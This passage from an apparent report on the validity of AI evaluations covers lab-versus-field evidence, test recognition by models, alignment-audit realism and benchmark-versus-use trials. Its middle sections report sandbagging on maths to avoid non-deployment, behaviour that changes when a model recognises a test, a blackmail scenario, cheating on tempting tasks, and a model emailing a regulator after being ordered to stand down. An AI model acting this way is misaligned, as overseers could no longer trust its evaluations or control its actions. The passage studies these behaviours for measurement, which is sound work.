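*Reconsidering fidelity in simulation-based training* recommends abandoning the word "fidelity" and separating physical resemblance from functional task alignment, which is how well the simulator's task matches the real one. A rubber tube may be good for practising stitches if it resists the needle like a blood vessel, whatever it looks like. *Fidelity in simulation-based training in diverse professions* found that more fidelity doesn't always help people transfer skills to work.

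These are studies of training, so they are only indirect evidence about testing. A simple simulator might teach a skill well but be a poor way to decide who is ready to operate. The research on training has gaps too. Imperial College London's *The Wrong Question in Immersive Learning* says the field still hasn't fully dealt with Norman and colleagues' complaint that most studies compare a simulator with no training at all.

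### Laboratory and field results

Psychologists have more direct evidence about whether artificial conditions give the right answer. *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (Mitchell, 2012) collected 217 comparisons between laboratory and field results from 82 meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of many others). With one outlier excluded, the correlation between laboratory and field effects was 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match. A 1999 study of 38 topics had found a correlation of 0.73.

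But the match varied a great deal between fields.

| | Occupational psychology | Social psychology |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between laboratory and field | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Effects that reversed direction in the field | 2 of 71 | 21 of 80 |
| Correlation for small laboratory effects | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Correlation for medium laboratory effects | 0.84 | 0.57 |

Across all disciplines, 14% of the effects reversed. In the 1999 data, for example, trying to win somebody's favour improved their ratings of you in university experiments but slightly lowered them in field studies. Without occupational psychology, the overall correlation falls to 0.55.

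The average effect was 0.17 in both settings, but the differences between paired results had a standard deviation of 0.18, about as large as the average effect itself. The matching averages can therefore make the laboratory look more accurate than its individual results were.

Mitchell's results don't show that resemblance is useless. In the Association for Psychological Science release *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, he said that occupational psychologists often try to bring the workplace into the laboratory, while social psychologists more often try to evoke the same thoughts and feelings by different means. He recommended more field studies and more everyday realism. *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982) had argued the opposite, that generalisation depends on what the setting means to the participants rather than on how ordinary it looks.

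The closer match in occupational psychology fits Mitchell's view but doesn't establish it. Occupational psychologists also studied more large effects, which hold up better everywhere. Effect size can't be the whole explanation, because the match was closer in occupational psychology for both small and medium effects. But the fields also differ in their topics, which could account for some of the gap. On leadership, occupational psychologists' laboratory studies did worse than social psychologists', with a correlation of 0.63 compared with 0.93, though these figures come from only 10 and 7 comparisons.

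A benchmark designer can't use these figures to predict how much an artificial test will mislead. Fradera (2012) warns in *How do occupational psychology lab experiments hold up in the real world?* that even the strong result for occupational psychology doesn't guarantee that a particular laboratory effect will have the same strength or direction at work. Similarly, even if nine artificial tests of refund agents have matched results in the shop, the tenth may not.

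### When people quote artificial tests too widely

The strongest practical objection to artificial tests is that people repeat the results without the conditions that produced them. Mook's defence covers experiments designed only to show what can happen, so it doesn't justify readers in taking the results as evidence of what usually happens.

Researchers have overgeneralised even from studies of whether laboratory findings generalise. Mitchell found that they often cited the 1999 study as evidence that their own new laboratory findings would generalise, although it covered only 38 topics and its results for gender differences were inconsistent. A leading social psychology textbook then used Mitchell's correction in a similar way. Replication Index's *Social-Psychology Textbook Audit* (2019) criticises the textbook for citing him to support the claim that field effects have mirrored laboratory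 effects in many areas, especially when the laboratory effects were large. The claim is true but incomplete, because students of social psychology would also want to know that about a quarter of the effects in their own subject reversed.

In AI research, a result may not even carry over to another artificial test that looks almost the same. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, compared two widely used versions of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling. A learning method called SAC solved the first version, and two other methods did about as well or better. On the second version, SAC struggled and the other two earned no reward.

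The second robot has an extra joint, and its simulation keeps running after a fall. Voelcker and colleagues made the first simulation keep running too, but SAC and one of the other methods scored about the same as before, so this difference doesn't explain most of the gap. A researcher who had tested only on the first robot could truthfully report that all three methods made it hop, but a claim that they work on legged robots would have been wrong about the second robot, which also has one leg.

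Evaluators can make such misuse harder by stating the test conditions with the result. AISI does this for its narrow tasks. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if those tasks resemble the ones in its suite and the model runs in AISI's setup with 2.5 million tokens per task. The branch could report its stress test the same way: "When we made the payment system fail halfway through a request, the agent paid twice in 30 of 200 cases." A manager who repeats the whole sentence is unlikely to mistake 30 in 200 for the agent's ordinary error rate.

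## Tests that the system can recognise as tests

The branch's stress test probably works even if the agent can tell that the payment failures are staged, because recognising a test doesn't give a system an ability it lacks. But recognising a test can lower a system's score. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which a model did worse at mathematics after reading that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right.

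Tests of behaviour are more exposed to this problem, because they measure which of several things a system will do when it is able to do any of them. Suppose the branch tells its agent to ask a manager before paying out more than $200. The agent can just as easily pay without asking, and the branch wants to know how often it does.

Suppose the agent breaks the rule on 1% of the large requests that it treats as tests and on 8% of those it treats as real. If it recognises 90% of the test requests, the rate measured in the branch will be 1.7% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8%). In the shop, where it mistakes 5% of real requests for tests, the rate will be 7.65%. The gap of about 6 points is the difference in how often the agent treats requests as tests (85 points) multiplied by the difference in how often it then breaks the rule (7 points). The gap would disappear if the agent behaved the same way whether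 or not it recognised a test, so evaluators need to know both how often it recognises tests and how much that changes its behaviour.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that detected emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during them. The cars met the standards in the laboratory, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, those with 2.0-litre engines emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, and those with 3.0-litre engines up to nine times.

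The software used ordinary signals to recognise the test. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the official notice, which lists the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. A car on laboratory rollers can reach motorway speed without anyone turning the wheel. The test also followed a fixed driving pattern so that it could be repeated, which made it easy to recognise.

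The laboratory measurements were accurate, but extrapolating from them to the road was a mistake. Regulators uncovered the software after independent analysis, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. A week after its first notice, the EPA announced that it would screen for such devices.

A language model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's software, which was designed to cheat. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, 2026) found signs of this distinction inside models that had not yet had any of the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

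### How evaluators measure recognition

The simplest way to find out whether a model recognised a test is to ask it afterwards whether the conversation was one. But the question suggests that it might have been. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models still put the probability of a test at 15% to 55% when their instructions said they were dealing with real users. An evaluator therefore has to ask the same question about real conversations and compare the answers.

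Evaluators can also check whether a model mentions a test in the reasoning it writes before its answer. AISI did this in scenarios that gave models a chance to sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned first, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%.

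This method avoids the leading question but misses whatever the model doesn't write down. Heidari and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on six openly available models. At its best layer in each model, the probe distinguished test prompts from real ones clearly better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to a set of test prompts contained no sign of recognition, and the probe's readings hardly predicted which answers did contain one. The probe may have responded partly to other differences between benchmark questions and ordinary chat, so its readings don't prove that the models silently recognised the tests.

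A third method is to give a classifier transcripts from tests and from real use, and check whether it can tell them apart. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used separate copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify GPT-5.2's transcripts. The copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from ordinary tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Most of the judgements seemed to be based on obvious signs of format, such as exam-style questions.

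The classifier is given the finished transcript and told to look for a test, whereas a model in the middle of a task has neither the full transcript nor that instruction. Summerfield and colleagues object to treating these two situations as the same. They compare it to claiming that an image classifier knows whether its own computer is indoors because it can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones. Even if one classifier can't tell the transcripts apart, a stronger one might.

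The choice of method can change the result enormously, even for the same model.

| Measure | In tests | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 transcripts that the classifier calls tests | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| GPT-5.2 reasoning about how it is overseen or graded | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
| GPT-5.2 stating that it faces a test of its alignment | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |

The test figures in the last row come only from alignment tests, which check whether a system behaves as its developers intend. A developer who reports that "recognition was 5%" tells readers very little unless they also name the method and give the figure for real use.

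### What recent models show

Early reports were mostly isolated observations. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) mentions that in 2024, during an information-retrieval task, Claude 3 Opus spontaneously reasoned that it might be in a test. The paper also cites Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and found in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise alignment tests and often identified their exact purpose. Summerfield and colleagues note that Apollo called this analysis less rigorous than its published papers. In March 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya wrote in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of tests had already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

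System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, have since recorded further increases in test recognition. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 stated significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested. According to the newsletter writer thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's card reports more signs of recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* describes much higher recognition in Google's model of that name, with mixed evidence about its effect. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no recognition to nearly the American level within months.

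The most specific figure comes from the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of its audit transcripts, a judge concluded that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the card offers little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction. Readers who want to correct the card's safety scores therefore don't know whether to raise or lower them.

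Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

### Recognition can make a model look worse

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that models behaved worse in a test than in use, the opposite of what most people worry about. The test measured whether coding agents respect warnings. They compared six models' behaviour in it with behaviour in similar situations in records of real use at OpenAI.

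Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models stated that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the genuine warning for a trick. When Hsu and Arnesen told models only that they were being evaluated, scores did not change significantly, but naming the right or wrong purpose moved scores substantially in opposite directions.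 The test cases matched real ones only approximately, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

A small experiment on a newer model had a different result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts a model to cheat and added one line saying that it was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The line may have had more effect than Hsu and Arnesen's plain statement because it mentions behaviour, which partly reveals the test's purpose. The work covers one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

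The branch could easily run the same kind of check by adding such a line to half of its test requests. If the agent breaks the $200 rule equally often with and without the line, that is some reassurance, but not much if the agent already recognises nearly all of the requests as tests.

### Making scenarios more plausible

Many alignment tests use Petri, an open-source tool in which one model, the auditor, invents a scenario and plays the users and the software for the model under test. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a copy of the tested model criticise each move before the auditor made it. The auditor revised several candidate moves, and the copy picked the one that looked most like real use.

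To measure the gain in realism, researchers showed a copy of the tested model one audit and one real transcript and asked it which was more realistic. If the copy couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the audit about half the time.

| Tested model | Audit chosen before | Audit chosen after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

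The audits improved but were still easy to recognise as tests. Copies of the tested model helped choose the moves and then judged the result, so some of the improvement may reflect what that model rates as realistic.

The extra computing could have been used for audits of 235 turns instead of 30. Those longer audits produced more worrying behaviour but were less realistic. The revisions also moved the audits away from what they were supposed to test, especially for GPT-5.5. In the ordinary audits, most of GPT-5.5's worrying actions were drastic ones, such as emailing a regulator, taken when it had evidence of wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down and had nobody to turn to. The more realistic audits never created that situation, so its lower score doesn't show that it would behave better in it.

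Souly and colleagues at AISI had more success by reproducing the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, a commercial coding agent. When they ran ordinary tasks through the copy, the best model could tell these sessions from real ones only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But the models still picked out the sabotage scenarios as more like tests, because of the task itself.

### Building tests from real use

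Williams and colleagues built tests from real ChatGPT conversations instead of inventing scenarios. They removed everything after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. On all three of their measures of recognition, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. On one of those measures, a classifier, the rate for ordinary tests was 18 to 19 times the rate in real use.

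The method raises privacy concerns, and addressing them narrows the sample. The researchers used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying details. They also left out business accounts, temporary chats and, for technical reasons, anything with an attached file. The results are therefore weaker evidence about how a model behaves with a company's documents.

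Like a trial with real customers, the method also tends to miss rare events, such as a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and using weights to correct the results, as the branch did with its disputed requests. Oversampling can't help with a danger that no past conversation could have triggered.

Repeating the test is difficult when the system uses tools, because the files and services it worked with have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses in coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. At first, a classifier mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the imitating model had read-only access to network services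 and more complete records than most organisations keep: the original session, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past responses.

Outsiders can't repeat a test built on private records. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) proposes using public conversations instead. In Williams and colleagues' study, estimates from a public collection were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

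A test can also start from a real work session and continue it with invented events. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) checks whether the invented part makes the session less realistic. A judge compares both the original session and its continuation with 30 other real sessions, 10 of which contain misbehaviour, so that misbehaviour alone doesn't mark a transcript as a test.

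OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that a test setting one generation of models finds realistic may look artificial to the next. Evaluators therefore have to measure again how well each new model recognises tests, and a change in score between generations may partly reflect a change in that recognition.

### The dispute over contrived scenarios

Summerfield and colleagues doubt that elaborate fictional scenarios reveal much about how models tend to behave. In one experiment, a model acting as a company's assistant learned from an email that an employee was having an affair, and blackmailed the employee. The experimenters acknowledged that they had closed off other ways of reaching the model's goal and put it under strong pressure. Summerfield and colleagues think the experiment shows that a model can behave this way, but reveals little about how often it would do so in ordinary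 use.

Summerfield and colleagues compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The psychologist Herb Terrace studied recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Someone who writes a test scenario can prompt a model in the same way, so Summerfield and colleagues want control conditions. If a model wavers when told both to finish a task and to shut down, researchers could check whether it also wavers when given equally contradictory instructions about which of two desserts to choose. If it does, the wavering may have nothing to do with avoiding shutdown.

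In reply, Souly and colleagues at the same institute argue that many of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't do yet. A model could then reasonably suspect a test however good the simulation is. If it was later given the same tasks in real use, it would probably suspect a test there too, so the evaluation could still represent its behaviour fairly.

This is a good reason to construct rare situations, and Mook's argument about artificial experiments supports using them to show what can happen. But that doesn't make the percentage of bad outcomes a rate of misbehaviour in use, because the evaluator chose how often the situation occurs and how much pressure it applies. The argument about suspicion also holds only if the same tasks turn up in use and the model is about as suspicious of them there.

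Both reassuring and alarming results are weaker evidence when a model can recognise the test. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but note that awareness of the test complicates this finding. In the blackmail experiment, a model that took the story for fiction might have been acting out a role in it.

The branch would face the problem if it wanted to know whether its agent would pay $5,000 on the orders of someone claiming to be the finance director. No log contains such a message, so somebody has to write one. The branch could send two versions of the order, one from the supposed director and one from an ordinary customer, and compare how often the agent pays. A large difference would show that the claim of authority affects the agent under those conditions. If the agent refuses both and writes that the messages look like a test, the branch still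 doesn't know how the agent would respond to a message it believed was real.

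## Checking a benchmark against outcomes in use

Benchmark scores may be a poor guide to what happens in the shop even if the evaluator samples the right tasks, makes them lifelike and keeps the agent from suspecting a test. The evaluator has to compare the scores with outcomes in the shop to find out whether they are a good guide.

### Setting up the comparison

The retailer's criterion is a correctly settled refund request, but the retailer still has to decide how to tell whether a request was settled correctly. If it counts complaints, it will miss customers who got money they weren't owed and customers who gave up after a wrongful refusal. It would do better to have a senior clerk review a random sample of requests 60 days after they were settled, when the returned goods have arrived and customers have had time to dispute the decision.

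The retailer then needs scores and outcomes for the same systems, with the same model version, scaffold and instructions in both the benchmark and the shop. Suppose it runs five agents on its suite and then tries them in the shop. It assigns real requests to the agents at random, and a clerk checks each decision before any money is transferred.

| Agent | Error rate in the suite | Error rate in the shop |
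|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 6% |
| 2 | 4% | 7% |
| 3 | 6% | 8% |
| 4 | 9% | 12% |
| 5 | 13% | 15% |

The suite ranks the agents correctly, so the retailer can use it to pick the best of these agents. But it understates their error rates, which are all 2 or 3 percentage points higher in the shop, and agent 1 meets the 5% threshold only in the suite.

A suite can also fail to predict how much an update will reduce an agent's errors in use. Suppose an update to agent 4 cuts its error rate from 9% to 5% in the suite but only from 12% to 11% in the shop, perhaps because its developer tuned it on requests similar to those in the suite. The retailer then can't rely on the suite to decide which updates to install.

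### Too few systems, or systems that are too alike

Five agents are a very small sample. If scores had nothing to do with outcomes, ranking five agents by score and by outcome would still give the same order by luck once in 120 times. With three agents, it would happen once in six. The strength of the relationship is even harder to estimate. A correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.28 to 0.99 with five agents, and from 0.61 to 0.90 with 29. Three versions of one model also provide less evidence than three unrelated models, because they probably share weaknesses.

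When agents' suite scores bunch near the top, their correlation with outcomes in use falls, even if the underlying relationship is the same. Suppose an agent's success rate in the shop is its suite score minus 3 points, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. Among agents with suite scores spread evenly from 60% to 95%, the correlation would be about 0.96. Among agents that score between 93% and 96%, it would be about 0.28. A strong correlation across a wide range of agents therefore doesn't show that the suite can separate the leaders, and a suite with a weak correlation among the leaders may still be useful for rejecting bad agents.

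The retailer could easily create this problem by trying only agents with high scores. Since a clerk checks every decision during the trial, the retailer can include one or two lower-scoring agents without much risk.

### Benchmarks that all reflect general ability

Strong models tend to do well on most benchmarks, so even if the refund suite ranks agents in the same order as their performance in the shop, a public mathematics benchmark might produce the same ranking. In that case, the retailer would have gained little by building its own suite.

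*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) developed a method for checking whether a machine-translated version of MMLU, a large English set of multiple-choice exam questions, can substitute for locally written tests. The study ran 29 models on seven pairs of tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages. It checked one benchmark against another, but the same method works for checking a benchmark against outcomes in use.

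They first compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.89 for a set of Swedish entrance and licensing exams, so about 19 in 20 pairs of models ranked in the same order on both tests. It was 0.82 for the Danish citizenship test and 0.51 for questions about Swedish people and events.

They then predicted each model's score on the local test with two equations:

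1. local score = a + b × log(model size) + c × reading score
2. local score = a + b × log(model size) + c × reading score + d × translated score

The reading score comes from a comprehension test in the local language. If the second equation predicts much better than the first, the translated test provides information beyond size and language skill.

The translated score explained a further 12.8% of the variation between models on the Swedish exams. On the Danish citizenship test, the rankings had agreed well, but the translated score explained only 0.9% more of the variation, and that result depended on which model families were in the sample. It added nothing statistically significant on the Swedish facts test, which was the only one with open-ended answers, so the format may be partly responsible.

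A small increase in explained variation can still matter. On Estonian school exams, size and reading score already explained 95.4% of the variation, and the translated test explained a further 2.4%, about half of what remained.

Five agents are too few for the retailer to fit equations like these. It could instead look for two agents that the suite and a public benchmark rank in opposite orders, and see which order matches their performance in the shop.

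### Medical advice for the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) compared benchmark scores with how well people did when using the models. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems and asked what care was needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and which conditions might be responsible. Three randomly chosen groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

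When the models got the descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and worse at naming conditions.

The transcripts show that information was lost both from user to model and from model to user. In conversation with people, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, often because the user hadn't described enough of the problem. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary facts. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and people were poor at picking the right one.

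Bean and colleagues then checked whether a standard benchmark would have predicted this. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. The models' accuracy on these questions was largely uncorrelated with people's results, and scores above 80% sometimes corresponded to human results below 20%. Simulated patients did better than people, and their results predicted people's results weakly or not at all.

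The trial doesn't establish how the models rank. Command R+ came last of the three at identifying conditions on its own and first in conversation, but the margins of error in conversation were about 6 points and overlapped.

The trial took place in 2024, with participants who were reading about symptoms rather than experiencing them. Bean and colleagues didn't test newer models and say it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores would lead to better results for users. The percentages are probably out of date, but an exam that supplies the relevant facts still can't show whether a model would get them from a worried person who doesn't know which ones matter.

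### Novices in a biology laboratory

Models also do well on written biology tests, which has raised the fear that they could help an untrained person do dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 people with little laboratory experience, who spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety classifiers.

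Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and people who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this.

The trial is weak evidence that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. At the low rates they observed, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps and succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

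They suggest two reasons why models helped novices less than benchmark scores had indicated. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and can tell when an answer is wrong, whereas novices often can't. Novices may also fail to get information that a model could provide. Two in five participants never showed a model a picture of their work.

The participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and were given GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 towards the end. No comparable laboratory trial appears to have covered models released in 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate of risk.

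### Experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR's first trial, found a slowdown that coding benchmarks hadn't suggested. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. With tools and models from the first half of 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected AI to make them faster.

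A coding benchmark measures whether a model can produce a patch that passes the tests. METR measured whether people who already knew a project finished their work sooner with the model's help. Such people have less to gain from that help than people new to the project.

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. For those ten, tasks now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more.

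These figures probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 44. If she submits only the first eight, the trial will show no effect.

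METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off people who would otherwise have accepted the restriction. Some participants found it hard to say how long a task took because they worked on something else while an agent ran. In a February 2026 progress report, METR concludes that recent models seem to speed developers up materially, but this kind of trial has become unreliable. It is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, and a return to fixed tasks.

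The trial data predate most of the models released in 2026. In a later survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how much such estimates had differed from measured times.

### Code written and software released

Time saved on a task is itself a proxy if the buyer cares about finished products. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted AI tools between 2022 and 2026. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

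| Measure | Multiple of its level without AI, after adopting all three generations of tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Judging the tools by lines of code would suggest that they had transformed the industry, but the gain in releases was much smaller, though still useful.

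Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. In their model, each stage combines output from the previous stage with human effort. A simplified stage that gives the two equal weight would be

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to their estimate of 0.25 for the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace the other. If code and effort both start at 1 and only code triples, output rises by 24%. With unlimited code, it rises by only 26%, because the reviewers' effort still limits output.

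The study used matched comparisons rather than random assignment, pairing each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, before the tool had spread so widely. As a check, it repeated the analysis on coding tools without AI. It covers mainly public projects, so it misses most software that firms write for themselves.

They also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps became more common in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

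More code can also create more work. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review, cites records from 22,000 developers in which review time, bugs and incidents grew several times faster than individual output. The review is less reliable on METR's follow-up. It describes the result for the original developers as essentially unchanged, but METR's estimate for them went from 19% slower to 18% faster.

### Where the link holds

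Better models have nevertheless brought larger benefits. Demirer and colleagues estimate that autocomplete raised releases by 10% and interactive agents by a further 20%. They also found that the effects on developers' activity followed the dates of major model launches. METR's two trials are weak evidence for the same conclusion.

The link between benchmark scores and outcomes in use is stronger when people use a model for tasks like those in the benchmark. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked through biology benchmarks on a computer, and access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The gain was much clearer than in the laboratory, where participants also had to handle the equipment and judge whether their cells looked healthy.

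Greg Burnham makes the same point when he defends GPQA by arguing that a score is good evidence about similar tasks. In his Epoch AI interview, he adds that benchmark builders should therefore choose tasks that matter in themselves. He would expect a high score on GDPval to show that people can hand over self-contained reports to AI, which he says matches his experience over the past year. He compares this to software, where agents have changed how engineers spend their days without replacing them.

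His colleague Tom Adamczewski replies that nobody can say exactly which tasks count as similar. He thinks GDPval's builders hoped it would give early warning of automation, and that it didn't. Epoch AI made the same complaint in February 2026, when GPT-5.2 had already matched human experts on GDPval but AI's economic effects remained muted.

The evidence fits Burnham's claim better than the hope that a score will predict effects on the economy. The medical trial shows that "similar" has to be understood narrowly. The people and the models faced the same ten cases, but the people also had to describe the case to a model and decide which of its suggestions to believe.

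### Open-ended trials judged by experts

An evaluator can give a system some open-ended work and ask an expert to judge it, rather than asking whether a benchmark predicts success at such work. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave agents each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results.

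The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar result. A benchmark made up only of coding tasks would have measured the agents' success at engineering but not their lack of progress on the questions.

The design has two strengths. The answers weren't public, so no model could have memorised them, and the graders had spent months on the same problem. But the graders may have favoured work that resembled their own, although the question allowed other approaches.

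The results are hard to repeat or compare. Once a paper is published, later models may have had access to it, so the next trial needs new papers, which may be easier or harder. Two failures also leave the success rate very uncertain. Agents that succeeded on 78% of such questions would still fail on two in a row about 5% of the time. Running several systems on each paper at the same time at least allows a fair comparison between them, and keeping their output lets other experts grade it later.

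Someone with less money can still learn a lot. A staff member at Epoch AI spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get agents to do each of three tasks from his organisation's work. Claude Code rebuilt a web page for an economic model, but the rebuilt version's predictions were badly wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article, but even after two rounds of comments he would rather have rewritten it from scratch. ChatGPT's agent copied an article's text into the publishing software but invented the footnotes. He judged each result by whether he would use it, which is highly relevant to him. But another writer might have been satisfied with the article, and he might judge the same work differently next year.

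The retailer could try something similar by giving an agent ten of its most complicated disputes and asking the clerks who settled them to read the results. This might reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought to include in the suite, though it wouldn't give the retailer an error rate.

### How the SWE-bench sets lost their relevance

A benchmark may stop being a useful predictor even if its tasks stay the same. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 coding problems and keeping 500. It became a standard measure of progress. In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark after the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

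OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those flaws mattered less when models were weaker. A model that solves a third of the benchmark fails about 333 problems, so those 82 could account for at most a quarter of its failures. They could account for most of the failures of a model that scores 80.9%, since it fails only about 96.

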